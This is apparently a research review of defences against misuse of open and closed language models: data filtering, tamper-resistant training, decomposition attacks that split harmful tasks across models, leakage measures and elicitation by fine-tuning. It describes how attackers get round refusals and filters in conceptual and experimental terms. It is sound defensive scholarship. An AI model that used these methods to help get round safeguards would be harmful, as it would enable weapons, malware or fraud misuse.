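Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Two other research teams filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues further tested one team's models and found that the filtering gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning either. They suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A willingness to be offensive or to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model can learn it from almost anywhere.

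If this is right, filtering training data can't make a model's refusals permanent and can only reduce how much the model can help with misuse after someone removes them.

Some knowledge also has harmful and legitimate uses that are hard to separate. Defending a computer network takes much the same knowledge as attacking one, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit one ability without the other. When Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model scored only about a tenth lower than the unrestricted version in the company's internal security test.

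O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about the subject. They had another language model rewrite the documents with subtle and glaring errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text in the style of biology helped the models exploit weaknesses in the test.

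### Training against a simulated attacker

Developers have to filter data before training, and may not find out that the filter failed until the end of a long and expensive run. On a finished model, they can instead use unlearning or related methods such as circuit breaking, which trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces the same internal states. These methods tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back.

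Tamper-resistant training tries to fix this by including the attacker in the training process. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed one such method, TAR. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then works on two levels. On the inner level, a simulated attacker takes the model's weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes them for $K$ steps. In its simplest form, with $L_{\text{attack}}$ as the error that the attacker wants to reduce and $\alpha$ as the size of each step, this is

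$$\theta^{(0)}=\theta,\qquad \theta^{(k+1)}=\theta^{(k)}-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta^{(k)}\big),\qquad a(\theta)=\theta^{(K)}.$$

The result, $a(\theta)$, is the model as the attacker leaves it. On the outer level, the defender looks for original weights that make this attacked model as harmless as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\theta)\big)\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

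Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attackers, $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over them, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures how much of the harmful ability the attacked model has. The second term, $L_{\text{retain}}$, measures damage to the model's ordinary abilities before any attack. Without it, the defender could satisfy the first term by filling the weights with random numbers. The two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts.

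Solving this exactly would require tracing how every change in the original weights affects every later step of the attack, which is impractical for a large model. TAR approximates the solution by working out which change would make the attacked model less harmful, then making that change to the original weights, as if the attacker's adjustments would stay the same.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error explode during the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

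They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks on it. These are the results for proxy questions on biosecurity, next to those for a standard unlearning method called RMU:

| Model | General knowledge, before attack | Biosecurity questions, before attack | Biosecurity questions, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
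| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Before the attacks, RMU and TAR appear about equally effective. Afterwards, RMU has almost no effect, while the TAR model still scores much closer to random guessing than to the undefended model. However, TAR reduced general ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects tested.

TAR was far less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 64% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

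### Why the protection may not extend to real attackers

The outer formula averages over $\mathcal{A}$, the attackers that the defender thought to simulate, so it places no limit on what other attacks can do. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, some protection did carry over to longer attacks. The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, and the model held up against many attacks of 500 steps. But TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones. The team expected that future work could easily fix these weaknesses, and showed that it could patch particular ones.

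The developer of an open-weight model has to finish patching its defences before release, and the attacker can then study them before choosing a method. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Few Steps Further* that this problem is common to the whole field. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each relies on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some protect against changes to the weights or internal states up to a certain size, and others against a short simulated attack. A few tie harmful and useful behaviour together, so that training the model to do harm should also ruin its general abilities. In every case the protection is built into the weights at release, and nothing maintains it while somebody else changes them.

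Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, later re-tested TAR and one other defence with colleagues. According to Zloczower and colleagues, details as minor as the random seed, the number that fixes the random elements of a training run, changed the results enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations.

This helps explain the gap that Casper and colleagues found between the thousands or tens of thousands of examples that developers claim their defences withstand and the several hundred steps that the best defences last in independent tests. These figures are hard to compare because a training step usually covers several examples, so several hundred steps could use several thousand examples. But the claims still exceed the test results by a factor of ten or more when both are in the same unit. Hossain and colleagues restate the developers'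 claims as thousands or tens of thousands of steps, and O'Brien and colleagues put the resistance of the best earlier methods at dozens or hundreds of examples.

Zloczower and colleagues found in 2026 that most of the defences they tested only delay the return of harmful behaviour, although one kept harmfulness low on one model.

Delaying an attack still has some value if the extra work deters people. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so they see making harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous" as the most such techniques can achieve. Several hundred fine-tuning steps are far from onerous for anyone who already knows how to fine-tune a model. Thorough data filtering comes closer to the goal, mainly because the attacker has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model.

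### Supplying the missing knowledge

An attacker may not need to train knowledge into the model's weights, because the model can get it from its input instead. People routinely give language models documents to read, and AI agents search the web and work from what they find.

O'Brien and colleagues measured how well filtered models can use information given to them. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The models took the test "closed-book", without the abstracts, and "open-book", with them. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book test. Filtering had removed facts about one subject from the training data, but the models could still understand a passage about it.

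Circuit breaking was more useful in the open-book test than against fine-tuning. Models with circuit breaking resisted giving the right answer even when the supplied text contained it. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking also withstood several other attacks better than models with only one of these defences. But no defence or combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test, because fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the supplied text provided the information that had been filtered out of the training data.

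The provider of a closed model can address this weakness by monitoring the text that customers supply. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could even make use of the weakness, by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that the model can read only for trusted users. Someone who has downloaded a model can avoid these controls, and Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard against supplied text that also resists tampering.

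How much an attacker would gain is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document can also read it, so the model may add little. In their test, they also gave the model an abstract containing the answer to each question. A real user would have to find the right source among many, judge whether it was reliable, and apply it to a task with many steps. Human experts are better than other people at searching for information in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be worse than an unfiltered one. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

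The supplied text could also come from another model. The open-book test didn't include this case, but a filtered model can use a chatbot's answer just as it can use a journal page. A stronger model could save the user much of the searching, because it can tailor an explanation to the exact problem and answer follow-up questions when the first attempt fails. Even a closed model with working safeguards answers ordinary scientific and technical questions, and some of those answers may supply what the filtered model lacks.

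## Splitting a harmful task among several models

A user can turn a closed model's harmless answers into something harmful by splitting a task into parts and requesting each part separately, a method called task decomposition. They might send all the parts to one closed model and combine the answers by hand. With an open-weight model that doesn't refuse, they can also get help with the parts the closed model would refuse, including combining the answers.

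People already misuse models through series of ordinary requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from an OpenAI threat report in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. Asking for a cover letter or for help with an interview question is ordinary. The applicants may simply have asked for what they needed, with no plan to avoid detection, but a safeguard that checked only one request at a time would have had difficulty detecting the fraud either way.

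### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

The theoretical argument comes from Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*. They treat a filter as a rule that divides all possible texts into permissible and impermissible ones, and replaces any impermissible text with something else, such as a refusal. Suppose that an impermissible text $w$ consists of permissible parts $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ arranged in a structure $S$:

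$$w = S(e_1, \ldots, e_n).$$

A user can request each part in a separate conversation. The filter then receives only one part, without the others or $S$, so it can only judge that part on its own. One of the paper's examples is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions also appear in legitimate software, so a provider that blocked them all would block a lot of ordinary programming. The paper compares this to a loophole Isaac Asimov found in his own fictional laws of robotics, in which several robots together poison a person, each by doing something that seems innocent to it.

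A stricter filter doesn't solve the problem, because any text can be broken down into single letters, and a useful model has to be able to write letters. But someone who can assemble a dangerous document letter by letter must already know what it contains, so they learn nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the attacker needs to know the task's structure and which parts to ask for, although the model may sometimes supply the structure too. Splitting is therefore most helpful to someone who understands how a harmful task fits together but can't do some of the steps.

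The 2023 paper also proves that if users can tell a model to answer in a code, a filter that sees only the answers can't separate harmful ones from harmless ones. Any innocent-looking answer might be a harmful one in disguise, so the filter would have to allow everything or block everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user specifies, which models in 2023 often couldn't do reliably. Splitting a task doesn't depend on this assumption, because the answers aren't encoded.

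### Measuring how much the answers give away

If harmless answers can add up to harm, counting a model's harmful answers will miss some of the danger. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much closer the answers bring an attacker to solving a forbidden problem. The attacker in their set-up is a small language model. Let $q$ be the forbidden question, $a^*$ its correct answer and $h$ everything the attacker has learned from the safeguarded model. The attacker gives the correct answer a probability of $p(a^* \mid q)$ beforehand and $p(a^* \mid h, q)$ afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

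$$\text{IIL} = p(a^* \mid h, q)\,\log \frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}.$$

The logarithm compares the attacker's belief after the conversation with its belief before. The factor in front lowers the score if the attacker is still unsure. For example, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm is the same. But the leakage (using natural logarithms) is 1.98 in the first case and only 0.02 in the second, where the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

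The team tested the measure on 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. At least one of two safety filters had flagged each question, so asking it directly would have triggered a block. The small attacker could ask up to six questions of a model with about 70 billion parameters and filters on its input and output. Splitting the problem leaked more information than PAIR, a common automated jailbreak, and set off the filters less often. It also worked about as well against a model that had undergone unlearning, even though this had cut the model's own score on the full question set from 66% to about 38%.

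Splitting often failed too. Many of the small models' sub-questions left out context needed to answer them. Some problems can't be usefully split. When the answer is a single fact, the attacker can only ask for that fact, and in one such case the sub-question repeated the original question. The questions used in the test are also only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

#### What a limit on leakage would cost

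A provider could try to cap the leakage from each answer at $\epsilon$, whatever the attacker asks. Glukhov and colleagues prove that $k$ answers in separate conversations then leak at most $k\epsilon$, plus a term for how far the answers depend on each other. To keep the same limit on total leakage, the provider has to lower the cap on each answer as it allows more questions. For example, if the dependence term is zero, a provider that wants to keep the total to at most 0.1 over 20 questions would have to hold each answer to 0.005.

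Legitimate users would also get less from those answers. The paper gives an upper limit on what an ordinary user can learn from one answer. The limit is $\epsilon$, plus the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who already knew the forbidden answer, plus whatever the model reveals in favour of harmless answers to the forbidden question. If the user's question has little to do with anything forbidden, that uncertainty is large and the cap takes little away. For a security analyst who needs to know how some malware works, the useful answer and the forbidden answer are nearly the same, so a tight cap leaves the analyst with almost nothing.

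To apply the cap, a provider would need a list of forbidden questions and a good idea of what attackers already believe about each. The result is therefore more useful for understanding the trade-off than for building a filter. The team points to data privacy as a precedent. Removing names from datasets didn't protect people, because others could combine the records with other information, and researchers eventually turned to methods that limit how much any release can reveal.

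### Sending each part to the model best suited to it

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) drops the requirement that every part of the task be harmless. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult part that is harmless with an easy part that is harmful. A frontier model can do the difficult part and has no reason to refuse it. A weaker open-weight model can't do the difficult part, but it can do the easy one and won't refuse. The final version of the paper was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

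Their threat model, a formal description of what the attacker has and wants, starts with a set of models $\mathcal{M}$. Each model $m$ turns a prompt $x$ into an output $m(x)$. A test $r$ gives $r(o) = 1$ if the output $o$ is what the attacker was after, such as a working malicious program, and 0 otherwise. At turn $n$ the attacker $a$ looks at the record $\tau$ of all earlier prompts and outputs, and picks the next model and prompt:

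$$(x_n, m_n) = a(\mathcal{M}, \tau, r), \qquad o_n = m_n(x_n).$$

The attacker wins as soon as an output from any model in the set $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies $r(o_n) = 1$, and loses after $N$ failed turns. A frontier model can therefore contribute to a win without producing anything harmful itself. A developer that tests its model in isolation covers only the case in which $\mathcal{M}$ contains that one model.

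The definition needs a limit on the attacker's own ability. Otherwise, someone who could write the malicious program unaided could meet it by asking a model to copy the program out. Jones and colleagues argue that real attackers are limited when they want to automate the misuse and must fix a strategy in advance, and when the models can do things that people can't. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

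To see why combining models can help so much, suppose a task has one hard, harmless part and one easy, harmful part, and that success on one doesn't affect the chance of success on the other.

| Who does the work | Hard, harmless part | Easy, harmful part | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 0.9 | 0 (refuses) | 0 |
| Weak model alone | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Strong model for the hard part, weak model for the harmful part | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

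The chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances of completing its two parts. Alone, the strong model never succeeds and the weak one succeeds 4% of the time, but together they succeed 72% of the time. Making the strong model better at refusing harmful requests wouldn't change that rate, because it already refuses all of them.

The benefit of combining the models depends on how much better the strong model is at the hard part. If the weak model's chance on that part rose from 0.05 to 0.5, it would succeed alone 40% of the time. The pair would still succeed 72% of the time, so the strong model's contribution would fall from 68 percentage points to 32. The 72% figure also assumes that success on one part is independent of success on the other, which is optimistic. A weak model may be worse at altering a sophisticated program than a simple one, in which case the true figure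 would be lower.

### The four experiments

Jones and colleagues tested the idea in four settings in the spring of 2024. In each, they compared a pair of models with two baselines. In the first, they asked a single model for the whole task at once. In the second, they split the task but had the same model do every part. Splitting alone can improve a model's work, so only a gain over both baselines is evidence that the second model contributed something.

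#### Insecure code and explicit images

In the first two experiments, the researchers chose the split themselves. The attacker in the coding experiment wants a program that works but contains a deliberate security flaw, perhaps to slip it into a public software project and exploit it later. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, supplied 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 cases. In each case, a frontier model wrote a secure program and a weaker model then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the program would run and whether someone could exploit the flaw.

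Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2.0% of cases when given the whole task in one request, and in 3.3% when the task was split in two and it did both parts. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused, but together the two models succeeded in 42.7% of cases. Llama did poorly alone because it lacked the skill to write the program, which Claude supplied. Refusals don't explain Llama's low success rate, which barely changed when splitting the task cut its refusals from 46% to 3%.

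Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B rose from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B rose from 25.3% to 31.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and did slightly worse with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku than alone. Llama 2 13B did not exceed 4.0% with any partner, because it refused about 84% of the time even when it had a finished program to alter. The weaker model's refusals can therefore stop the attack, but users can remove them from an open-weight model.

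The image experiment used DALL-E 3, a closed OpenAI image generator that declines to depict nudity, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open-weight one that often left out part of the description. The attacker wanted realistic nude images of adults in particular scenes. DALL-E 3 drew the scene without nudity, then a version of Stable Diffusion built for editing altered it. For people in implausible settings, such as eating lunch in space, the pair succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 2% for Stable Diffusion alone. The researchers labelled these images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method produced each one.

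#### Hacking scripts and manipulative posts

People can't always see how to split a task, so in the other two experiments the weak model did it. It invented three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the original task. These solutions only showed the weak model what competent work on a similar problem looks like, and didn't become part of the final product.

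On 130 hacking tasks, each solvable with a single program, splitting the work with a partner model raised Mixtral's success rate from 10.8% to 21.5%. Mistral 7B improved from 2.3% to 5.4% with the same partner, but that is a rise from three successes to seven and could easily be luck.

In the last experiment, on political manipulation, Mistral 7B had to write social media posts that would interest a particular reader and make them think worse of a particular politician. GPT-4 simulated each reader's reaction using past posts from a fake account run by a Russian disinformation operation. Mistral succeeded 47.3% of the time when given the whole task in a single request, and 71.7% when the task was split and Claude 3 Opus helped. But it reached 68.0% when it did all the parts itself, so most of the improvement came from splitting the task. Claude's help made more difference when the posts had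 to work on two readers at once.

| Task | Weak model | Strong model | Weak model alone, one request | Weak model alone, task split | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Insecure code | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Insecure code | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |
| Images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
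| Images, implausible settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| Images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 54.0% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Posts aimed at one reader | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 47.3% | 68.0% | 71.7% |
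| Posts aimed at two readers | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 17.7% | 25.3% | 33.7% |

The strong models in these pairs never scored above 1.5% alone.

#### Do better models make it worse?

Jones and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as either model improves, but their evidence for this is weaker than for their main result. Replacing Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, with Claude 3 Opus, the largest, raised Llama 2 70B's success rate on insecure code from 39.0% to 42.7%. Each figure has a standard error of almost three points, so the difference may be due to chance. On hacking scripts, the same change raised Mixtral's success rate from 17.7% to 21.5%, with even larger standard errors.

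The differences are much bigger among the weak models, from 4.0% with Llama 2 13B to 42.7% with Llama 2 70B. But the smaller model refused most of the requests and the larger one hardly any, so the comparison doesn't separate ability from willingness. A trend is plausible, since a more capable model should give better help, but these experiments didn't test it cleanly.

### How far to trust the 2024 results

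The jump from about 3% to 43% is too large to be noise, but it is less certain that GPT-4 judged the programs correctly. It assessed them by reading the code, and neither security experts nor actual attacks confirmed its verdicts. Jones and colleagues say that expert labels for all 12,000 outputs would have cost far too much, and admit that some of their own team struggled to assess the code without a model's help. Equal leniency towards all the programs wouldn't create a gap between the pair and the single models, but a bias towards polished code might, because the programs that began as Claude's work were probably more polished.

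The tasks were also synthetic, and Claude wrote those used in both coding experiments. A malicious program that meets the requirements of an exercise still falls short of a successful attack on a defended network.

Jones and colleagues made only light attempts to jailbreak the frontier models, and they suspect that stronger jailbreaks would have worked on some of the tasks. An attacker in 2024 might therefore have got everything from Claude 3 Opus alone. But they argue that splitting a task would still work against a model that nobody can jailbreak, so this method should matter more as safeguards improve.

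Brown and colleagues also object that later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the paper's example tasks. Combining models adds nothing if the strong model will do the whole task. Claude 3 Opus did refuse nearly all of the tasks in the original tests, but the requests openly stated a malicious purpose, which makes refusal more likely. Brown's team has a similar objection to the question set behind *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions when asked directly, and splitting the questions up made the answers worse.

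### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

To avoid these problems, Brown and colleagues built a test out of questions that a weak model can't answer and a safeguarded model won't. They define the uplift from the strong model on a set of tasks $T$ as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model can already do the tasks, $\Delta$ has little room to rise, however helpful the strong model is.

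The team had a language model rewrite public biology questions into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several strong models without strict safeguards agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weaker open-weight models got it wrong in at least four runs out of five. Of the 4,800 candidates, 50 multiple-choice questions (about 1%) met these criteria. A seven-billion-parameter open-weight model then split each question, consulted the strong model and chose a final answer. The team also ran four established jailbreaks on the same questions, with the same limit of twelve calls to the strong model.

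| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting | Improved splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |

The improved version split problems into more parts, using a weak model that the team had trained on harmless questions to split them better. Jailbreaks worked better than splitting against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about equally well against the two Claude models. GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models, but it still gave the attacker correct answers about half the time when questions were split into parts. Jones and colleagues had predicted this result for well-defended models, though the evidence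 here relies heavily on GPT-5.

GPT-5's 1.3% is easy to misread because the score counts refusals as wrong answers, so a model that refuses every question scores lower than one that guesses. The fair comparison is with the weak model alone, which scored near the level of guessing. The uplift is therefore smaller than the 49-point difference between the first and last columns. The test has only 50 questions, so each is worth two percentage points. Its answer key comes from agreement among language models, which can all make the same mistake. Choosing the right option from a list is also much easier than carrying out the work the question describes.

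Safeguards had some effect on the attack. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the whole questions and 48.3% of the parts, so it still refused roughly half of what the weak model asked. In the invented example above, a strong model that refused half of the harmless requests would cut the pair's success rate from 72% to 36%. A model this cautious would also refuse people who ask such questions for good reasons.

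Splitting reduced accuracy on questions that the strong model was willing to answer, so the method's benefit comes from getting round refusals rather than from solving problems better. The researchers also tested whether a filter that looks at one prompt at a time could detect the parts of a split question. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. An off-the-shelf filter scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. After training on examples of each attack, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. The lower scores on split questions fit the theoretical argument from 2023, although 0.76 is well above guessing, so the parts can be told apart from innocent questions to some extent. Monitoring that connects a user's queries has more information for detecting this kind of attack.

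#### Fraud and cybercrime

Tests of individual models provide similar evidence. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compared requests that stated a criminal purpose with requests for the same help broken into harmless-looking tasks. The harmless framing raised the answers' actionability scores by an average of 0.86 points across the models, and from 1.25 to 2.03 for Claude Sonnet 4. The jailbreaks tested had no clear effect, but they were simple, and more sophisticated ones would probably do better, according to the study. Because each test used only one model, the results are evidence about splitting and framing, not about combining models.

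#### Larger helpers and partial refusals

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), the most recent test, examines whether more capable helpers make the attack more effective, which the 2024 experiments left open. It uses 600 harmful goals collected from several fields. The same open-weight model, which had no refusals, split every goal into five harmless-sounding questions and later combined the answers. Only the model that answered the questions changed. Four language models then compared the results in pairs and voted on which would give more practical help towards the harmful goal.

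Within the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and the Gemma 3 family (1 to 27 billion), answers from larger models tended to win. This is better evidence than the 2024 Claude comparison because the size range is much wider and the same model does the harmful part throughout. The comparison between families is less clear. DeepSeek's model refused 11.1% of the questions outright, more than any other, and did comparatively badly. The researchers link the two because an outright refusal gives the attacker nothing to assemble.

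GPT-5.2 did well against the others despite its caution. It refused only 1.8% of the questions outright but partially refused 19.2%, the highest rate of any model, declining some of the request and answering the rest. Liao and colleagues think a model that detects a risk can still provide useful fragments this way.

They also offer a theory of why better models should be riskier helpers. Let $R_n$ be the probability that answers from a model of size $n$ add up to something forbidden, and $R^*$ the same probability for an ideal model that reproduces the patterns in its training data perfectly. If $\Delta_n^{(i)}$ measures how far the real model's answers to part $i$ differ from the ideal ones, then for $k$ parts

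$$\left|R_n - R^*\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta_n^{(i)}}.$$

Larger models usually have a smaller $\Delta$, so their risk must lie closer to $R^*$. If the training data contain the scattered ingredients of something harmful, $R^*$ is high and a good enough model's risk will come close to $R^*$. This doesn't prove that risk always rises with size, or that a model can supply ingredients missing from its training data.

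In practice the bound is loose. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once its right-hand side reaches 1. With five parts, that happens when $\Delta$ averages 0.4 per answer, or only 0.0008 per token (in natural-log units) for a 500-token answer. The theory gives a reason to expect the trend, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

The votes in these experiments rank the helpers against each other, so they don't measure how much any helper added to what the open-weight model could have produced alone. The judges were also language models, so a fluent but wrong plan could have won a vote.

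#### When the open-weight model is strong too

Newer models have overtaken both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and open-weight models have changed even more. The weak model in Brown and colleagues' main results had seven billion parameters. Someone who can run a far larger one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would have a model that splits tasks more skilfully but also needs less help. The invented example suggests that needing less help could greatly reduce the gain from combining models, since the gain is largest when the weak model can hardly do the hard part. The percentages from 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier closed model adds to the best open-weight models today.

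Brown and colleagues argue that closed models could still provide uplift even if open-weight models caught up completely. A provider may run the same model a hundred times faster than an attacker's own computer can, or connect it to tools and private data that the attacker doesn't have. An open-weight model might also have more knowledge while a closed one reasons more reliably over long tasks, and an attacker could use each for what it does best.

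In all of these attacks, the user has to go back to the closed model for every new task, and the provider can cut off access. An elicitation attack is meant to improve the open-weight model permanently by training it on the closed model's harmless answers.

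## Training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues tested elicitation attacks on questions about chemical weapons. The team included Erik Jones, who led the 2024 experiments on splitting tasks between models, and researchers from Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude models were the main teachers, meaning the closed models that supplied the harmless answers. Chemistry is a demanding test because one wrong detail can ruin a whole procedure.

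### How the attack works

An attacker writes questions on a harmless subject that overlaps with the harmful task, has a safeguarded closed model answer them, and fine-tunes an open-weight model on the questions and answers. The open-weight model must already have had its refusals removed. Because the questions are harmless, the closed model's safeguards have nothing to block.

Kaunismaa and colleagues wanted any improvement to come from harmless material alone, so they had a language model rate how relevant each question's subject was to weapons and dropped all questions above a low score. A real attacker could keep the borderline material, so in this respect the experiment may understate how effective the attack is.

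Unlike task decomposition, an elicitation attack needs the closed model only to supply training data. The fine-tuned open model then works alone, including on tasks the attacker hadn't thought of when collecting the answers, and the attacker can copy and share it. The provider can detect the attack only while the attacker is collecting answers, when it would see only a customer asking a lot of ordinary chemistry questions.

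The attacker needs some experience with fine-tuning but doesn't need to know how to break the harmful task into parts, as someone who splits a task does.

According to Kaunismaa and colleagues, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on theft of model weights and on attacks through the developer's own service, such as jailbreaks. None explicitly covers someone using ordinary access to gather training data for an unguarded model.

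### Performance gap recovered

The team measured the attack by how much of the distance between the two models it closed. Let $m$ be a score on the harmful task, $W$ the weak open model before training, $F$ the same model after fine-tuning, and $S$ the strong closed model. The team jailbroke the strong model for this purpose, since it would otherwise have refused and scored nothing. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

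$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}.$$

Suppose the open model scores 1.5 before training and 2.3 afterwards, and the closed model scores 3.5. Training has closed 0.8 points of a 2.0-point gap, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 40%. The PGR would be 0% if training left the open model's score unchanged, and negative if training lowered it.

These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the initial gap between the models as well as the gain. A smaller open model that starts at 0.3 and gains the same 0.8 points has a PGR of only 25%, because its gap was 3.2 points. When two models start almost level, a small gain can produce a large PGR. For example, an open model that goes from 3.4 to 3.6 when the closed model scores 3.5 has a PGR of 200%.

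To avoid such cases, the team excluded any task on which the closed model's lead was no more than four times its standard error. It then averaged the percentages for the remaining tasks, giving each equal weight. This is statistically sensible, but the average only describes tasks on which the closed model is clearly better. It leaves out tasks that the open model can already do about as well, where an attacker has little to gain from the closed model.

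### Grading the answers

The eight tasks came from an earlier Anthropic study of output filters. The team had to judge the quality of the answers from the text because nobody would test them in a laboratory.

The earlier study collected good answers from a version of Claude without refusals, listed the technical terms that kept appearing, and scored other answers by how many of those terms they contained. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that an answer could score well even if its steps were in a physically impossible order. A keyword count also treats all mistakes alike, although some make a procedure slightly less efficient and others destroy the product.

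Their replacement, anchored comparison, uses a language model as the judge. For each task, the judge has reference answers from strong models and a list of three or four subgoals that any good answer must achieve. It compares the new answer with the references on each subgoal, looking at technical accuracy, detail and whether the steps make sense together. The score runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the references. The references don't have to be correct, because they only provide a fixed point for comparison.

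The team checked both methods in three ways:

| Check | Anchored comparison | Keyword count |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts on which of two answers is better | 88% | 75% |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| Score of published, expert-checked procedures for harmless chemistry | 4.6 out of 8 | 40% of keywords |
| Score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same harmless tasks | 2.6 out of 8 | 82% of keywords |
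| Score of Llama 3.3 70B on the same harmless tasks | 0.8 out of 8 | 40% of keywords |

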